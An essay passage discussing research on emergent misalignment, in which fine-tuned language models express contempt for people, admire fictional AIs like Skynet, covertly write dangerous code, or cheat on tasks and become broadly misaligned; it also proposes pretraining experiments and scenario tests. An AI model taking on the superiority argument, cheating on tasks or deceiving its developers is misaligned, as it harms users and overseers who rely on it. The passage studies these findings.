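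According to such an answer, people rank below machines, so machines may disregard people's freedom. This is most of the argument that many stories imply, and Radius says much the same in *R.U.R.* The code contained nothing about human inferiority. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, reported that one of these models named Skynet and AM when asked which fictional AIs it admired.

A model that talks like this may be playing a villain rather than expressing real contempt for people. The same models often gave normal answers, and a settled attitude would probably be more consistent. When the researchers changed the training examples so that users asked for the insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was just as bad, but there was now an innocent reason for writing it. The original models had apparently learned something about what sort of character would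 secretly give people dangerous code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for this character inside a model by comparing its internal activity before and after such fine-tuning. They found patterns that they associated with misaligned personas. One of these, which they called a toxic persona, was especially good at predicting whether a model would behave this way. A toxic persona doesn't have to be a machine, however, and the internet contains far more examples of unpleasant people than of unpleasant robots.

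Tice and colleagues provide some evidence that fictional robots aren't needed for a model to become harmful. They took their own models, which had been pretrained on different mixes of text, and fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All four models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, and none of the mixes consistently protected against this. The filtered model, whose pretraining text contained very little about AI, was as vulnerable as the others.

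When asked what it thought about women and men, the filtered model once replied that men have a natural advantage and should therefore make most of the decisions. This is the same argument that superiority gives a right to rule, applied to people rather than machines. A model whose training data contained little about Skynet could have learned it from the human history that Stephen Cave describes. This is only one answer, but it shows that a model can produce the argument without learning it from stories about robots.

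Stories about AI might still determine whom the model ranks highest. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worries the problem could become much worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman. Most of their training text about ordinary assistants is harmless, but the text about superhuman AIs is much darker. If Hubinger is right, today's polite chatbots are a poor guide to how later models will behave, because they don't yet see themselves as the machines in the stories.

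The same paper describes a more realistic case. Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on its tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Standard post-training made it behave well in conversation but not when it carried out tasks on its own. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the association between cheating and being bad. As with the security class, what the model learned depended on how it interpreted its own behaviour.

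### Removing only the fiction

An experiment could separate the effect of fiction about AI from that of other writing about AI by pretraining models on four mixes of text: one with everything, one without the fiction, one without the non-fiction, and one without either. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000, so training one model on each mix would cost about $140,000. Training three on each, to see how much the results vary by chance, would cost about $420,000.

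Sorting the text might be harder than training the models. A review of *The Terminator* is non-fiction but retells the plot. Many essays about AI risk open with an imaginary scene, and the AI Futures Project wrote its scenario as a story but offers it as a forecast. Researchers would have to decide where such texts belong before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could move the ambiguous ones to whichever side gave the answer they wanted.

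Researchers would also need to ask different questions to learn anything about contempt, since an AI can deceive its developers without despising them. They could offer a model a plan that helps with its task but harms a town, and change only the description of the residents. A model that spares a town of engineers but not a town of people with dementia is ranking people by ability. If a model harms both towns, the researchers could increase the harm to see whether it ever refuses, since an indifferent model would not.
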